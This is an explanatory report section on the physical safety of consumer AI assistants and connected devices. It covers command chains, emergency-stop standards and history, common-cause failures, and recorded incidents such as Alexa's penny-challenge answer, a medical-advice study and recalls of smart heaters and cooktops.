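# Physical safety risks of consumer AI assistants and the design of reliable shutdown

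## How a home assistant comes to control physical things

A consumer AI assistant is software that takes spoken or written requests and either answers them or acts on them through other services and devices. An assistant that only reads out the weather poses little physical risk, but households now connect assistants to heaters, kettles, locks, window motors and, in a few cases, robots. A wrong command can cause one of these devices to burn, shock, trap or strike someone. The usual remedy is to switch the device off, but "off" can mean that the software has finished its task, that the heat or motion has stopped, or that no electricity reaches the device, and one of these can be true when the others are not.

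### The products

Smart speakers are the most familiar product of this kind. In October 2026, Amazon (2026) announced a $99.99 Echo Dot with a built-in hub that passes commands to lights, locks and thermostats, so customers don't need a separate one. Amazon says hundreds of millions of people use its new Alexa features. Customers can also use the current version, Alexa+, through tablets, a phone app and a website (Engadget, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). The app can control devices too, so someone can switch on a heater while away from home.

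Some owners let a large language model (LLM) control their devices. An LLM learns from text and produces answers or, when connected to tools, commands. It can also serve as an agent, an assistant that carries out a task of several steps without approval of each step. Home Assistant, a program that connects the devices in a house, lets a language model control only the devices the owner has exposed to it, and bars models on its built-in interface from administrative tasks. Owners can grant more access than this. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes further sets of tools for outside AI apps, and some of these sets work only with an administrator's account.

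In *I Let the OpenClaw AI Control My Smart Home*, Leymarie describes connecting OpenClaw, an agent framework popular on the code-sharing site GitHub, to Gladys, the home-automation program he founded. He called the result impressive but advised readers not to install OpenClaw on their own Gladys server, because it was very early software, had broad access and had drawn criticism over security.

Home robots are the newest of these products, and there is little evidence of everyday use. The American company 1X takes orders for a humanoid named NEO at $20,000 and plans to start US deliveries in 2026, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. NEO is 168 centimetres tall and weighs 30 kilograms. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that it will at first do only basic chores on its own and will be blocked from cooking, and that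 owners can schedule sessions in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset steers it through harder work. Its rival Figure tested a robot in 30 unfamiliar homes and counted 56% of the trials as complete successes, but Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody outside the company has reviewed the results.

Humanoid robots and smart home hubs may merge. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a head of the humanoid robot NEO, without a body, that might sit on a mantelpiece and run the connected devices in the house.

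### From "turn the heater on" to a hot element

When someone asks a smart speaker to turn the heater on, the microphone picks up the request. In the standard Alexa setup, the speaker streams the sound to Amazon's servers until the person stops talking (*Towards Energy-Efficient and Low-Latency Voice-Controlled Smart Homes*, 2025). Speech recognition turns the sound into text, which then has to be turned into a command.

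Around 2015, home assistants interpreted requests using rules. Developers worked with explicit command patterns, and software sorted each utterance into one of the intents they had defined. All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025) describes the change to LLMs, with a routing system that chooses a model for each request. An LLM alone cannot operate a heater because it has no built-in way to call other programs, so Amazon built another layer to make those calls. Amazon calls the bundles of systems and instructions that handle particular kinds of task, including control of the home, "experts".

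The vaguer the request, the more the software has to fill in. *DESAMO* (2025), a research prototype for older people, turns the remark "It's getting hot" into a command that starts the air conditioner. Similarly, "I'm cold" could start a heater, whether or not the speaker wanted one on. Users often don't name the device at all. Amazon says Alexa then relies on clues such as which devices the owner has grouped together. Before acting, the system in *Adaptive Edge-Cloud Inference for Speech-to-Action Systems Using ASR and Large Language Models* (2025) checks that it supports the action, that the device exists, and that the command identifies one particular device. If a user says "turn on the light" without saying which, the system uses its history to select the light people turn on most. This is a reasonable way to choose a lamp, but the most-used heater may have a duvet against it.

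The output is a short message that Amazon calls a directive. It names the operation, identifies the device and carries information that authenticates the customer. The interface for switching devices on and off, *Alexa.PowerController*, defines no further parameters, so the TurnOn message cannot include a time limit or a maximum temperature. Any such limit has to come from a separate command or from the heater itself. The heater's maker can, but need not, require the user to confirm before Alexa switches anything.

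The directive can take several routes to the device. Amazon's *How the Alexa Connect Kit Works* describes them for a kitchen fan, and the routes for a heater would differ only at the end. The page also uses a tea kettle as an example, so Amazon has considered devices that get hot. If the speaker and the device both support Matter, a shared standard for home devices, Amazon's servers send the directive back to the speaker, which converts it into a Matter command and sends it to the device over Wi-Fi. Amazon's servers can also send the message directly to the device over Wi-Fi. A manufacturer with its own servers can instead write an add-on. Alexa then sends the directive to the add-on, which usually forwards it to the manufacturer's cloud, and the cloud sends it to the heater. Even on the Matter route, where the last step is local, Amazon's servers first interpret the request outside the home.

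A small computer inside the heater runs the firmware, the maker's built-in software. The firmware receives the command and signals a relay, an electrically operated switch. The relay closes, and mains current flows through the heating element and heats it. The relay and the element are actuators, parts that do something physical. The firmware or the maker's cloud then reports success, and Alexa can tell the user that the heater is on. That report is a software value, ON or OFF, supplied by the maker's program. If the relay's contacts had welded shut, a badly designed heater could report OFF while the element stayed hot.

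This chain can fail at many points, and the internet connection is an obvious one. *Towards Energy-Efficient and Low-Latency Voice-Controlled Smart Homes* points out that cloud-based voice recognition stops working when the network or the service goes down, so someone who turned a heater on by voice may be unable to turn it off the same way. Most LLM-based home systems have the same weakness because, as *AdaHome* (2026) observes, they typically run large models such as GPT-4 in the cloud. *AdaHome* belongs to a line of research that instead runs smaller models inside the home. These models don't depend on the network, but they still have to guess what the user means.

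In a robot, the steps are similar until the last one. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) describes a simulated home robot whose model receives a transcript of the microphone audio, a camera image and the current task. The model outputs one of 25 actions, such as moving to a place, picking something up or stopping. A spoken "stop" is therefore more text for the model to interpret, unless the manufacturer adds a separate control for it.

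### Hazards, harm and the safe state

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, is guidance from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. A heater's hot element is a hazard no matter who or what switches it on. An assistant mostly changes the probability of harm, because the heater can now come on when nobody nearby expects it.

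The Guide also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, including that of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Drying a towel on a heater clearly qualifies, and a child asking the speaker for heat seems to as well. A manufacturer cannot address these cases with only a warning in the app, because the Guide puts inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. It adds that risks are harder to control in a home than in a workplace, where training and protective equipment are available.

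An assistant can hurt someone without any actuator by giving dangerous advice that the listener follows, as could have happened when Alexa suggested that a child touch a coin to the prongs of a plug. An assistant that controls devices can also take a wrong or unwanted action, as in the heater case, even when the software carries out a command exactly as it understood it. A robot adds another hazard because its moving body can strike, crush or fall on a person who never spoke to it. SMARTmania reports that NEO almost fell while closing a dishwasher in one press trial, and that a human operator was controlling its movements at the time.

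People also come to harm when a device does nothing. A home that depends on connected heating can get dangerously cold if the heating does not start, and a lock that does not respond to commands can trap someone inside or shut them out.

This last kind of harm is why turning a device off is not always the right response. The safe state of a device is the condition in which it does the least harm. Guide 51 does not define the term, but it warns that a measure that reduces one risk should not create an intolerable new one. The safe state is off for a portable heater but on for a staircase light. A door lock has no single safe state, because it should be unlocked during a fire and locked against a burglar. Some walking robots need power and active control to stay upright, so their safe state is probably sitting or lying down, which they have to reach before losing power.

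### Three meanings of "off"

The table applies the three meanings to the heater.

| What "off" means | How it happens | Link it cuts | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the task | The user cancels the request or closes the agent | Model or rule | The heater, if the command has already gone out; routines that the user set earlier |
| Stopping the heat or motion | A TurnOff directive or the heater's own control opens the relay | Relay to heating element | Firmware and Wi-Fi, which can accept a new TurnOn; the assistant |
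| Disconnecting the supply | Someone pulls the plug or trips the circuit breaker | Mains to heater | The assistant, the cloud services and all other devices |

Ending the task is the weakest of these for safety, and its effect is easy to overestimate with an agent. Closing the program prevents further commands but does not reverse earlier ones.

Stopping the heat deals with the immediate danger but leaves the device ready to start again. For example, VentureBeat's *Alexa's new Wake-on-LAN feature turns on smart devices over local networks* explains that a television its owner considers off can stay connected to the network, and that Alexa can wake it with a special packet of data. In Amazon's *Alexa.WakeOnLANController Interface 3*, an ordinary request to turn on the TV triggers this. For machines, engineers divide this kind of stop into further categories, according to whether and when the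 power is cut.

A spoken "turn the heater off" passes through the same microphone, servers and firmware as the request that turned it on. If one of these is faulty, the command may never reach the heater. A switch on the device itself can avoid this problem. In Amazon's example of a kitchen light, the customer flips the switch by hand and Alexa receives the update afterwards. A heater's front button may protect less than it appears to, because on many electronic appliances the button only sends a signal to the firmware.

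Disconnecting the power supply does not depend on any of this software. But a heating element can still burn just after it loses power, and cutting power at the wall does not stop a robot that runs on a battery. Whether a heater resumes when the power returns depends on its design.

### Grades of evidence

Evidence about these harms falls into four grades. The first is a recorded injury, where a source documents that a person got hurt. The second is an incident without injury, a real failure that hurt nobody, such as NEO's near-fall, which happened in a trial and not in a customer's kitchen. The third is a demonstration, in which researchers produce the failure on purpose. A demonstration establishes that the failure can happen under the test conditions, but it is weak evidence of how often the failure happens in homes. Simulations also belong in this grade, but they are weaker evidence because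 no physical machine moved. The lowest grade is plausible but unobserved harm, which follows from how the devices work but has no known case to support it. An example is a fire that starts because the software guesses the wrong heater.

The grades rank how well established a harm is, not how severe or common it would be. Estimating how common a harm is requires a count of how often assistants are used, and such counts are rare. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026) reports that an Amazon manager said at the Japanese launch of Alexa+ that Alexa had carried out more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions in Japan within a year. If one action in a million went wrong, there would be more than 2,600 errors a year in Japan alone. Most would presumably be harmless, because a light that comes on by mistake rarely hurts anyone.

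Few humanoid robots are in ordinary homes, so a short list of recorded injuries would be weak evidence that they are safe there. Exame's *A China criou um robô de 4 metros que levanta meia tonelada* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped almost 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, by the consultancy IDC's count, but that 69% went to research and education, shows, and government data-collection centres.

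## Emergency stops before home assistants, to 2010

Factories put powerful automatic machines near people decades before homes did. In one of the earliest fatal accidents, a man entered a machine that could still move. In another, the victim's colleagues did not know how to switch the machine off.

### Robert Williams and Kenji Urada

In January 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, climbed to the third level of a storage rack where one-ton automated vehicles moved parts in and out. The vehicles were still active, and one struck him from behind and crushed him. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, he had gone in to fetch parts by hand because the inventory system had a fault, and nobody found his body for half an hour. Hackaday dates the death to 25 January, but the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems,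 Inc* (1987) gives 26 January.

His family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. Litton, the manufacturer, said it had supplied a lockout, a control that keeps a machine from running while someone works inside it. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989) records Litton's argument that Ford had agreed to train its workers and keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout was on. A jury awarded the family $10 million, and Litton settled for less without admitting negligence. The courts later refused to let Litton recover the money from Ford. They decided this under indemnity law, so their rulings don't establish whether the lockout was off when Williams went in.

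An emergency stop button would probably not have saved Williams, because he could not see the vehicle coming, it killed him instantly, and apparently nobody else was watching. He needed a machine that could not move while he was in the rack.

Kenji Urada was a maintenance worker at a Japanese factory. In July 1981 he was servicing faulty equipment next to a robot when its arm pinned him from behind and ruptured his internal organs, according to 藤森's *産業用ロボットの特別規制について*, a report funded by Japan's labour ministry. Opening the robot's safety fence disconnected its power, but Urada had climbed over the fence, so the power stayed on. Hackaday reports that he then started the robot by accident. His colleagues were unfamiliar with the controls and did not know that opening the fence would cut the power, so they could not help him until someone shut the robot down.

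The fence had a power cutoff that, as far as anyone has reported, worked. But its designers meant it to protect people who entered through the opening, and a bystander had no reason to think of a fence as an off switch. This is a good argument for a separate stop control that a person can recognise without having used the machine before. On factory machines, this control is usually a red mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background.

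### A robot that only looks switched off

Kawaguchi, Suguimoto and colleagues (1982), in *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA*, examined robot accidents for Japan's state institute for industrial safety, when the country had more than 90,000 robots. In one case, a worker climbed onto a conveyor to remove a badly machined part because the loading robot beside it had stopped. The robot was only waiting for its next signal. When he lifted the part, he seems to have triggered a limit switch, and the arm came down on his back. In another case, which resembles Urada's, a worker disconnected a machine from its robot, adjusted the machine by hand and reconnected it. The robot's arm, which had been waiting behind him, then pushed him against the machine.

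Both men had entered the robot's reach while it was still, and it then started unexpectedly. Kawaguchi and colleagues list seven reasons why a robot might be standing still, including an emergency stop, a detected fault, the end of a program and a wait for another machine. They single out waiting for another machine and merely holding position as especially dangerous, because in both cases the robot is still in automatic operation and can start without anyone pressing a button. They add that an arm approaching from behind can seriously injure a worker even when it moves slowly.

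Workers often had reason to enter a robot's work area. Kawaguchi and colleagues cite a 1981 magazine survey in which about 29% of robots averaged less than 100 hours between failures, and about three quarters averaged less than 1,000. Many robots also had to stay powered on while people were nearby, because one common way to program a robot was to stand near the arm and steer it through its movements with a handheld control box. A rule against approaching a powered robot would have made this work impossible.

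The injury counts are small and not very consistent. A Swedish survey described by Kawaguchi and colleagues found 15 injuries among about 270 robots in 30 months, or roughly one a year for every 45 robots. Power presses, which caused more injuries than any other machine in Japan, injured about one worker a year for every 50 presses. The institute's researchers warn, however, that conditions in the two countries differed. In 1987 a Japanese official counted ten deaths in nine years, six of them from unexpected robot movements (Associated Press' *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*). These figures are a poor guide to the risk in homes, where robots are lighter but the people around them have no training.

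A robot can also injure someone after it has stopped. In 1984 a 34-year-old die-casting operator in Michigan died after he crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor and the back end of a robot pinned him against a steel pole. The US public health agency CDC reported that the robot stalled and kept pressing on his chest. CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* notes that such poles are meant to limit an arm's movement if someone loses control of it, but that they can create gaps in which a worker can become trapped.

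Stopping the robot is not enough to free a person trapped by its arm, because someone also has to move the arm away. Designers therefore have to make sure that an emergency stop does not disable whatever would release the person. Under Japan's 2013 guidance on robots that share space with workers, employers should consider whether someone could free a trapped worker by hand, without power from the robot's motors.

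### What the authorities changed

Before Urada's death, Japan's workplace safety rules had no provisions specific to industrial robots. The labour ministry added them in 1983. As 藤森 explains, employers now had to fence off a running robot or take an equivalent measure, give special training to the people who programmed and inspected robots, and generally stop a robot before it was cleaned or repaired. 藤森 adds that under the older rules for machines in general, many accidents happened because nobody stopped the machine, or because whoever stopped it did nothing to keep someone else from restarting it.

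In December 1984, the American workplace-safety institute NIOSH recommended barriers with interlocked gates, which stop the robot when someone opens them, and a backup, such as a light curtain or floor sensor, that stops the robot when someone crosses the barrier another way. An interlocked gate alone would not have saved Urada or the Michigan operator, because neither went through one, but a floor sensor might have saved both. NIOSH also recommended that whenever someone had to work within a robot's reach, a second worker who could turn it off be present. Urada had colleagues nearby, but none of them could turn off the robot.

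These measures seem to have helped. 中央労働災害防止協会's *機能安全活用実践マニュアル ロボットシステム編* (2018), a safety manual the ministry commissioned, reports that robot accidents in Japan had declined but still numbered about 30 a year. In more than half of them, a robot struck or trapped someone.

### Emergency stop and emergency switching off

Engineers distinguish two controls that most people would call an off switch. An emergency stop immediately halts a dangerous motion or process and overrides all other commands. Emergency switching off disconnects the electrical supply when the electricity itself is the danger.

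A worker whose sleeve has caught in a roller needs an emergency stop. The control cabinet may still contain live parts after the rollers halt, but the worker is nowhere near them. A technician who touches a bare terminal on an electrical test bench, where nothing is moving, needs someone to disconnect the supply. A machine that presents both dangers may need both controls, and the maker has to label them clearly, because someone who presses the emergency stop and then opens the cabinet could get a fatal shock.

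Disconnecting the supply doesn't remove every danger either. Compressed air can still move a piston, a raised load can fall, and a crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet will drop it if the magnet loses power. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe a car factory where workers switched off a robot's hydraulic supply at the end of a job and its arm shot upward. They advise workers to release the air from a jammed compressed-air robot before trying to free its arm.

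The same distinction applies to a portable heater. Opening the relay stops the heat, but it may not help someone who is getting a shock from a damaged heater, because other parts can stay live until someone disconnects the supply.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power.

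In a category 0 stop, the control immediately cuts power to the motors and the machine coasts to rest. This suits a level conveyor belt, because friction soon halts the belt. It would be a poor choice for a machine with a heavy spinning part, which could keep turning for a long time.

A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to a halt and then removes the power. On a large lathe, for example, the motor brakes the spindle, and the control disconnects the motor once the spindle is still. This takes more equipment than a category 0 stop. The braking also depends on electronics that can fail, so designers often add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed period whether or not the braking has worked.

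A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. A robot arm that pauses with a heavy part in its gripper may stop this way so that its motors can hold the part up. The arm can then resume quickly and accurately, but a fault in the control system can also move it because the motors still have power.

For this reason an emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Manufacturers once meant different things by the term, as Kawaguchi and colleagues found in 1982. Some robots lost all power, some lost only motor power, and others braked and then held their position with the power on. The researchers warned that a robot could still move uncontrollably in this last state, and called for work on making emergency stops more reliable.

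They also found that a robot that stops very fast can throw the part it is carrying. The best stop category therefore depends on the machine and what it is doing. For a few machines, such as robots that balance on two legs, neither immediate power loss nor an ordinary braked halt is safe without further measures.

### How a stop control has to behave

ISO 13850 is the international standard for emergency stops. Its main requirements, and those of IEC 60204-1, cover what happens when someone presses the button, what happens afterwards, and what happens if the button or its wiring fails.

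An emergency stop takes priority over every other command and works in every operating mode. If a program sends a robot arm a command to move while someone is pressing the stop, the arm must not move. The same applies in manual mode, which Hackaday reports the robot was in when Urada accidentally started it. A spoken "stop" to a home assistant usually doesn't have this priority.

The control also latches, so the button stays down after the person lets go. Without latching, someone could hit the button, turn to help an injured colleague, and have the machine start moving again behind them. To end the stop, a person has to reset the button deliberately, usually by twisting or pulling it. If the machine is too large to see in full from one place, the person should first check that nobody is still inside.

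Releasing the button only permits a restart, and someone must then give a separate start command. This rule addresses the kind of accident that Kawaguchi and colleagues describe, in which a worker restores one connection and this triggers a waiting robot to move. Under an equivalent rule, a heater would stay off after its tripped cut-out was closed, until someone turned it on again. An assistant that stored an earlier "on" command and resent it would defeat the purpose of this rule.

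An emergency stop button has to force its electrical contacts apart. In many ordinary switches, a spring opens the contacts, but it may be too weak to separate them if a large current has welded them together. In an emergency stop button, a rigid part connects the button to the contacts, so the force of the person's hand breaks the weld. This does not protect the larger switch that carries the motor current, which can also weld shut, so designers often put two of these switches in series and have the control system check that both have opened before it allows another start.

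Finally, the machine stops if it loses the signal from the stop control. The stop circuit is normally wired so that a small current flows through it while the machine is allowed to run, and pressing the button interrupts that current. A cut wire, a loose terminal or a failed power supply also interrupts it, so the machine stops then too. If the button instead had to send a current to stop the machine, a broken wire might go unnoticed until someone pressed the button in an emergency and the machine kept running. A wireless stop control follows the same principle by regularly sending a message that means "all is well", and the machine stops when the messages cease.

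The disadvantage is that the machine sometimes stops for no good reason, which is expensive in a factory and tempts people to bypass the circuit. The principle is still sound for dangerous motion. A connected heater, by contrast, usually stays on until a command to turn it off arrives.

### Why the button comes last

Machine-safety standards treat the emergency stop as an addition to safe design, guards and interlocks, so a manufacturer cannot justify leaving out a guard by fitting an emergency stop. This follows the order of measures in Guide 51.

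An emergency stop can't replace a guard, mainly because it takes too long. Someone has to notice the danger, reach the button and press it, and the machine then has to come to rest. Suppose an arm moves at one metre per second, a bystander takes one second to react and press the button, and the arm then slows evenly to a halt in half a second. The arm travels a full metre before it starts to brake and another 25 centimetres while braking, which is more than enough to pin someone standing half a metre away. A guard or a light curtain can act before the person gets that close, and it doesn't depend on anyone being alert.

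People also hesitate to press the button. Kawaguchi and colleagues observe that larger production lines are harder to stop in an emergency because of the lost output. They suggest this is one reason workers try to fix a fault while a robot happens to be standing still. Someone at home might also hesitate to halt a robot that is carrying a full pan, or might not know where the button is.

The emergency stop is still important. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe it as the final means of ensuring safety because it can deal with faults that the robot's sensors miss, including faults in the sensors themselves. They mention an emergency stop that saved a worker as a robot was about to trap him. The button is most valuable in situations the designers did not foresee, so it makes sense to require one even on a machine with good guards.

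### When two safeguards fail together

Designers often add a second safeguard in case the first one fails. The second helps less if both can fail for the same reason. Engineers call a single fault that disables several safeguards a common-cause failure.

A demand is an occasion on which a safeguard has to act. If two safeguards each fail once in every 1,000 demands and their failures are fully independent, the probability that both fail on the same demand is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

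If 5% of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables both at once, the probability of a double failure from that cause is 0.05 × 1/1,000, or 50 in a million. The remaining 95% of failures are still independent, and they coincide with a probability of (0.95 × 1/1,000)², or about 0.9 in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, some 50 times the result of the simple multiplication, and the shared cause accounts for about 98% of the double failures.

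Changing the numbers shows which improvements are worth making. In the row with three safeguards, the shared cause disables all three.

| Design | Failures of all safeguards per million demands |
|---|---|
| Two safeguards, fully independent | 1 |
| Two safeguards, 5% shared cause | About 51 |
| Three safeguards, 5% shared cause | About 50 |
| Two safeguards, 1% shared cause | About 11 |
| Two safeguards, each ten times more reliable, 5% shared cause | About 5 |

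A third safeguard of the same kind adds almost no protection here. Making each safeguard ten times more reliable helps by a factor of ten, compared with a factor of 100 if the two were independent. With these failure rates, the shared cause is the larger problem once it accounts for more than about 0.1% of failures.

The 5% is an assumption for the example. The real share is hard to estimate because double failures are rare and a designer may not have thought of the cause that matters. Two sensors might depend on the same power supply, two relays might come from the same faulty batch, or one technician might have wired both safeguards incorrectly. Even safeguards as different as a light curtain and a gate interlock can be disabled together by a fault in a controller they share.

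The usual remedy is to use safeguards that work on different principles and share as few parts as possible. If a heater's app and front button both rely on the same firmware, a firmware failure can disable both. A thermal fuse, which cuts the current when the heater gets too hot, would still work.

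## Injuries and near misses with assistants and connected devices, since 2011

Courts and government agencies investigated the early robot deaths at length, but the evidence on home assistants comes mostly from owners' posts, news reports, recall notices and a laboratory study. It includes few injuries, and nobody was hurt in the best-documented case of dangerous advice. In seven recalls of heating appliances, knobs and gas burners account for nearly all the reported injuries, and wireless control accounts for at most one.

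### The penny challenge

In late December 2021, Kristin Livdahl's ten-year-old daughter asked the family's Echo speaker for a challenge. According to WHDH, a Boston television station, mother and daughter had been copying a physical education teacher's exercises from YouTube, and the girl wanted another one. Alexa found a challenge on the web and told her to push a phone charger partway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs.

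The stunt had spread on TikTok, and its dangers were public knowledge. Ostroskey (2020), then the Massachusetts fire marshal, had warned the state's fire departments about it almost two years earlier in *Viral Teen Video Resulting in Fire Incidents*. He wrote that the stunt caused sparks, damage to the electrical system and sometimes fire. He knew of two incidents in the state, a scorched outlet in a home and a fire at a high school.

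The Independent's *Why Amazon Alexa told a 10-year-old to do a deadly challenge* traces the text of the challenge to an article on Our Community Now, a Colorado website. The article called the stunt "stupid" and "disturbing" and told readers not to attempt it, but Alexa read out the description without the warning. Someone who found the article on a screen would probably have seen the warning too.

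Alexa described the stunt correctly, so checking the answer against its source would not have prevented it. Amazon needed a check on whether the instructions were safe to give to whoever was asking, and apparently had none that worked for this request.

Livdahl was beside her daughter at the time and said the girl was too smart to try it. No one was injured. HotHardware's *Amazon Alexa Shockingly Issues Potentially Lethal Challenge To A 10-Year-Old* reports that Livdahl posted the answer on Twitter, that Amazon's support account asked her for details the next day, and that Amazon later said it had taken "swift action" to fix the error. Amazon did not say what it had changed.

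On 28 December, The Verge (2021) asked Alexa for a challenge and could not get a similar answer. When asked for a challenge from the web, Alexa either did not respond or gave one from a very limited pool. The Independent explains that in such cases Amazon removes items from the set of answers Alexa can give. This works for answers that someone has already reported, but it does little to prevent Alexa from suggesting another dangerous stunt to a child, who might ask in different words when no parent is listening.

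Telling Alexa to stop talking would not have made the girl safer, because Alexa did not control the outlet and the prongs would have stayed live. Emergency switching off, for example at the circuit breaker, would have cut the power.

### Medical questions put to voice assistants

The penny challenge was one answer given to one child. Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues tested assistants for dangerous advice more systematically in *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018). Between December 2017 and February 2018, 54 adults came to a laboratory at Northeastern University in Boston and put medical problems to Siri on an iPad, Alexa on an Echo Dot and Google Assistant on a Home Mini.

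With each assistant, a participant worked through two problems about medication and one emergency. One medication problem was to find a headache remedy for someone who has asthma and a nut allergy and takes a blood thinner. In one of the emergencies, a dinner guest has trouble breathing and her face looks puffy. Participants could ask the assistant questions in their own words, as often as they liked, for up to five minutes. They then told the researchers what they would do, and a doctor and a pharmacist rated how much harm that action could cause.

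Participants attempted 394 tasks and settled on an action in 168 of them. The two raters judged that 49 of these actions could have caused harm, including 27 that could have killed someone. The table splits the results by assistant, with each assistant's task total calculated from the failure counts and percentages that Bickmore and colleagues give.

| Assistant | Tasks | Tasks ending in an action | Potentially harmful actions | Potentially fatal actions | Harmful share of all actions |
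|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 136 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 18% |
| Siri | 129 | 100 | 27 | 18 | 27% |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 57 | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| All three | 394 | 168 | 49 | 27 | 29% |

Alexa had by far the fewest harmful actions per task, mainly because it failed to help in 92% of tasks and so rarely gave participants anything to act on. The assistants differed less when participants did have an answer to act on, and 11 actions are too few to show that Alexa's answers were better than the others'. Participants trusted Siri the most, with a median score of 6 out of 7 against 1 for Alexa, and Siri led to the largest number of harmful actions.

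Some of the errors came from speech recognition. One participant told Siri about taking the opioid OxyContin for back pain and asked how many drinks were safe that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that drinking was fine until then. Another described a man who had clutched his chest and fallen. Siri misheard this, so the participant asked only what to do if someone falls, and got advice on helping someone who had fallen. The raters considered both outcomes potentially fatal.

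Bickmore and colleagues looked for the cause in 44 of the harmful cases and blamed the assistant alone in 13, the participant alone in 20 and both in 11. In the most common pattern, seen in nine cases, the participant left out part of the problem and the assistant correctly answered the incomplete question. But in 24 of the 44 cases the participant had begun with a complete and correct question, so telling people to phrase their questions more carefully would have prevented only some of the errors.

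This was all a demonstration, and nobody took any medicine or treated a patient. It shows that people will act on an answer that has little to do with their question, but the 29% is not an estimate of how often medical advice from a speaker harms people at home. Bickmore and colleagues wrote problems that they knew were beyond these assistants, and asked the raters to assume the worst case, including that someone might repeat the action over time.

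The three assistants worked quite differently from those that now run on LLMs, so the percentages don't apply to current assistants. The result for Alexa is probably still relevant, because an assistant that can't answer a medical question also can't give a harmful answer. An LLM can produce an answer to almost any medical question, so its users' safety depends more on whether the answers are right.

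### Ovens that came on at night

The June was a countertop oven with a camera inside. Owners could preheat it from a phone app or, as Amazon's *Introducing Cooking Capabilities in the Alexa Smart Home Skill API* describes, by asking Alexa. In 2019, three owners reported that theirs had heated up when nobody wanted it to.

The Verge described the cases that August. In May, one owner roasted potatoes in the early evening and forgot to take them out. The oven came on at 1:20 a.m. and baked them at 425°F (about 220°C) for more than four and a half hours. Another owner's oven came on at around 2:30 a.m. and broiled at 400°F until he woke four hours later. His security camera recorded the oven lighting up. In July, a third owner woke to a phone notification that her oven had finished preheating. None of the three reported a fire.

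June's chief executive, Matt Van Horn, said that owners had started their ovens by accident, for example by tapping something in the app while looking at recipes. One owner agreed that he might have touched the app while closing programs before bed. The Verge and Digital Trends' *Your smart oven might be more ready for breakfast than you realize* report that June's support team blamed Alexa in another case. Of these cases, that one comes closest to a voice assistant turning on a heating appliance by mistake. However, the claim comes from June, which had an interest in showing that its oven was not at fault, and neither outlet mentions an outside investigation.

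Techdirt's *Rogue 'Smart' Ovens* rejects the company's explanation and argues that an oven someone can preheat by accident has a design problem. This seems right, since stray taps on a phone are an obvious case of what Guide 51 calls reasonably foreseeable misuse. The user made a mistake, but the design was also at fault because the software let an accidental tap heat the oven for hours without requiring confirmation. One reader commented that he has to press a button on his own oven before each remote start.

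The Spoon's *June to Release Software Update to Prevent Accidental Oven Preheating* describes two changes that June planned. In September 2019, owners would get a setting to disable remote preheating, which would stay enabled by default. The following year, the oven would turn off its heating elements after a set time if its sensors found no food inside. The second change would not have helped the owner with the potatoes, whose oven had food in it. His oven was also the most likely to start a fire, because the food could burn.

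### Heaters and cooktops with faulty controls

In November 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall of smart space heaters sold under the Govee and GoveeLife brands. CPSC's *GoveeLife and Govee Smart Electric Space Heaters Recalled* (2024) covers about 512,500 heaters in the United States and 48,600 in Canada. Tests had shown that the heaters did not meet UL 1278, a voluntary safety standard, and CPSC wrote that this posed an overheating and fire risk "from wireless control features".

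The companies had received 113 reports of overheating, including seven fires and one minor burn. CPSC does not say how many of these were caused by wireless control, which feature was at fault, or whether anyone had used a voice assistant. A heater can also overheat for ordinary reasons, such as a loose connection in the plug or a blanket over the vent. The burn is therefore a recorded injury from a product with a wireless-control hazard, but there is no confirmation that a wireless command caused it.

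Even so, the notice is the strongest official evidence here that connecting a heater can make it more dangerous. To get a refund, owners had to unplug the heater, cut its power cord and send in a photograph of the result.

A cooktop can also turn itself on for reasons unrelated to a wireless connection. In August 2019, Whirlpool recalled about 26,300 glass cooktops with touch controls in the United States, and almost 3,000 more in Canada and Mexico, because their elements could come on by themselves. CPSC's *Whirlpool Recalls Glass Cooktops with Touch Controls* (2019) lists 133 reports of cooktops doing so. Fourteen involved heat damage to nearby items, four involved items catching fire, and two people had minor burns. Health Canada's *Whirlpool, KitchenAid and JennAir electric radiant heat cooktops recalled* says the elements could energise "without any consumer interaction", which rules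 out a bumped control.

Neither agency gives the technical cause. It might have been the firmware, the touch sensor or some other component, so the case should be classed as a fault in the appliance's controls rather than as a software failure. CPSC told owners to turn the cooktop off at the circuit breaker whenever they were not using it. A cooktop that looked off might still start heating, so the only reliable way to shut it down was to disconnect the power.

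No one blamed an attacker in any of these cases. None of them started with a network failure either, unlike the overheating of connected beds during a cloud outage in October 2025.

### Knobs and gas burners

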